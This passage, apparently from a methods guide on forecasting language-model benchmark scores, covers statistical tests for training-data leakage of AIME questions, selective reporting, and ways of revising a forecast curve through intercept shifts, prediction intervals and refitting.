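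The authors conclude that many reported reasoning gains reflect familiarity with the task. But their adjustment is reinforcement learning on maths problems, so it may turn the base model into a modest reasoning model. The narrower gap shows that these base models can score much better after a little extra training, not that reasoning training has no real effect. A forecaster still has to account for reasoning training when predicting the scores of models as released. The main comparison also covers small models that were already specialised in maths, so it provides little evidence about large reasoning models such as R1.

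### Testing for leaked exam questions

Developers can search their own training data for test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, including those of MATH-500, GSM8K and the 2024 and 2025 AIME. It checks for identical passages, near-duplicates and pairs of tasks with the same meaning. Outsiders rarely have the training data, so they have to look for signs of leakage in the scores.

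Zhang and colleagues did this for AIME 2025, whose questions became public on 6 February 2025. They reasoned that if AIME and MATH-500 scores are both S-curves in training compute, their logits should be roughly linearly related. They fitted

logit(AIME 2025) = α + β · logit(MATH-500) + γP + ε

where P is 1 for models released after the exam and 0 for earlier ones. All the models came out after MATH-500, so leaks from that benchmark could affect both groups. Leaked AIME 2025 questions could help only the later group and would make γ positive.

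Zhang and colleagues used 90 models whose MATH-500 scores fell in the range that both groups shared. The estimate of γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). They found no clear evidence of leakage overall, but could not rule out a modest effect. A p-value doesn't measure the size of a shift, so anyone repeating the test should also report γ and its confidence interval.

Even a significant γ would be ambiguous, because later models are more often reasoning models. The DeepSeek and Qwen3 pairs showed that reasoning can greatly raise maths scores with no change in training compute. If reasoning raises AIME scores more than MATH-500 scores predict, γ will be positive even without a leak, and if it raises them less than predicted, γ could be near zero despite a leak.

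One remedy is to add a second indicator, R, which is 1 for reasoning models:

logit(AIME 2025) = α + β · logit(MATH-500) + γP + δR + ε

This requires reasoning and non-reasoning models from both before and after the exam. OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models from before it, and the Llama-4 models are non-reasoning models from after it. The indicator is still crude, because later reasoning models may differ from earlier ones.

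Models released between two AIME exams could have trained on the older exam but not the newer one, so comparing their scores on both gives a cleaner test for leakage. Models released before either exam show how much the exams differ in difficulty. If those earlier models score 0.1 logits higher on the older exam and the later models score 0.6 logits higher, difficulty doesn't explain the remaining 0.5 logits. General preparation for AIME-style problems should help on both exams, so this advantage would point to leakage of the older one. Each exam has only 30 questions, so the comparison needs many models and ideally several pairs of exams.

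### Selective results and real changes in training

Short exams also make selective reporting easy. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 30 questions. Its score will vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, and the best of five runs will average about 61%. Reporting only the best run would make an accurate prediction appear to miss by more than 0.4 logits. The tester should set the number of runs in advance and report their average.

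Results can also be selective because only the strongest models attract attention or get tested. Scoring every model that meets the registered conditions reduces this problem. Zhang and colleagues argue that a broadly useful improvement will usually appear in several independent derivatives, so an isolated high score is especially suspect. The Llama-3.2-1B derivative that far outscored its relatives has a name that begins with "Benchmaxx", which suggests its maker was trying to score well on the benchmarks.

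The best evidence for a change in training comes from comparing models that differ in little else. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that longer reinforcement learning on the same dataset produced Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. Scores rose by at least 4 points on AIME and, on two tests of following instructions, by 4 points on IFEval and 20 on IFBench. Test settings are unlikely to explain gains within one developer's evaluation, but separating broader ability from preparation for these tests would still require new questions.

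*Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares ordinary instruction tuning with training on written reasoning for models of the same size. With general training data, reasoning training had a clear advantage in models with at least 3 billion parameters. On maths, reasoning models trained on 300,000 maths examples beat those trained on 1.3 million general ones. But maths-centred reasoning training lowered scores on general tasks, while ordinary tuning on the same maths data did not. A change in training can therefore make a maths forecast too low and a general-knowledge forecast too high. Raising both forecasts to correct the maths error would make the general-knowledge error worse.

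### Shifting the intercept

If the checks suggest a lasting change, the simplest revision is to add a constant to the prediction in logits and leave the slopes alone. For the four models at the start of this section, the constant is their average error:

(0.6 + 0.9 + 0.3 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.7

A prediction of 0.50 is 0 logits, so it becomes σ(0.7), or 0.67. A prediction of 0.90 rises only to 0.95.

The next model will not miss by exactly 0.7. The standard deviation of the four errors estimates how much models vary around the average:

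s = √((0.1² + 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.3²) / 3) = 0.316

The 95% prediction interval for the next model's error is then

0.7 ± 3.18 · 0.316 · √(1 + 1/4) = 0.7 ± 1.12

or from −0.42 to 1.82 logits. The factor 3.18 comes from the t distribution with three degrees of freedom. It is larger than the usual 1.96 because four errors give only a rough estimate of the spread. Inside the square root, the 1 allows for the next model's own variation and the 1/4 for uncertainty about the average.

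Converted back to scores, the interval for the next score runs from about 0.40 to 0.86, which includes the old prediction of 0.50. The average shift is clearly positive, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 1.2 logits. The tester can therefore be fairly confident that the old curve was too low on average, but can't predict the next score precisely.

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, roughly normal and equally large at every level of the prediction, and that the next model comes from the same population. Independence is the most doubtful assumption if several models share a base or a developer. Related models resemble each other, so their errors understate the variation among unrelated ones. If every pair of the four errors has a correlation of ρ and the next model is unrelated to them, the square root becomes

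√((1 + (1 + 3ρ)/4) / (1 − ρ))

With ρ = 0.5, the interval for a prediction of 0.50 widens to about 0.25 to 0.93.

A constant shift can also be the wrong correction, as it was for the smallest Qwen3 models, but four models are too few to estimate a new slope reliably.

#### Why the revised fit needs new models

After the shift, the four errors are −0.1, +0.2, −0.4 and +0.3 logits. Their mean is zero by construction, whatever caused the original miss, and the root mean squared error falls from 0.75 to 0.27. Neither number is evidence for the revision, because the shift was calculated from the same four models.

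Leaving out each model in turn and computing the shift from the other three gives a more realistic error of 0.37 logits. But the tester decided to revise the curve, and chose a constant shift, after seeing all four results. A proper test must use models released after the revised formula is published. The tester should score the old formula on them too, because it may do better if the original four models were unusual.

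### Refitting each period

In their rolling test, Zhang and colleagues refitted the whole boundary each period instead of shifting it. With hundreds of models, a refit can change the curve's slope and ceiling as well as its height. Their S-curve has four parameters, so it could pass through or very near four new scores and still predict the next one badly. With only a few models, shifting the intercept is safer because it requires estimating only one number.

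The average error is the wrong correction for a capability boundary, which is set at the 98th percentile. To correct the boundary, the tester would have to estimate that percentile again from a large new sample, so refitting makes more sense.

A middle option is to fit the old and new models together with a date indicator, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did. The indicator's coefficient, their θ, is the shift in the intercept in percentage points. Because the older models help estimate the slope, this takes fewer new models than a full refit, provided the slope hasn't changed.

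The cause of a miss still needs to be found when the curve is refitted. If leaked questions produced 0.3 of the 0.7-logit average miss, the revised curve would predict 0.67 for a new model unaffected by the leak, although 0.60 would be the better forecast.
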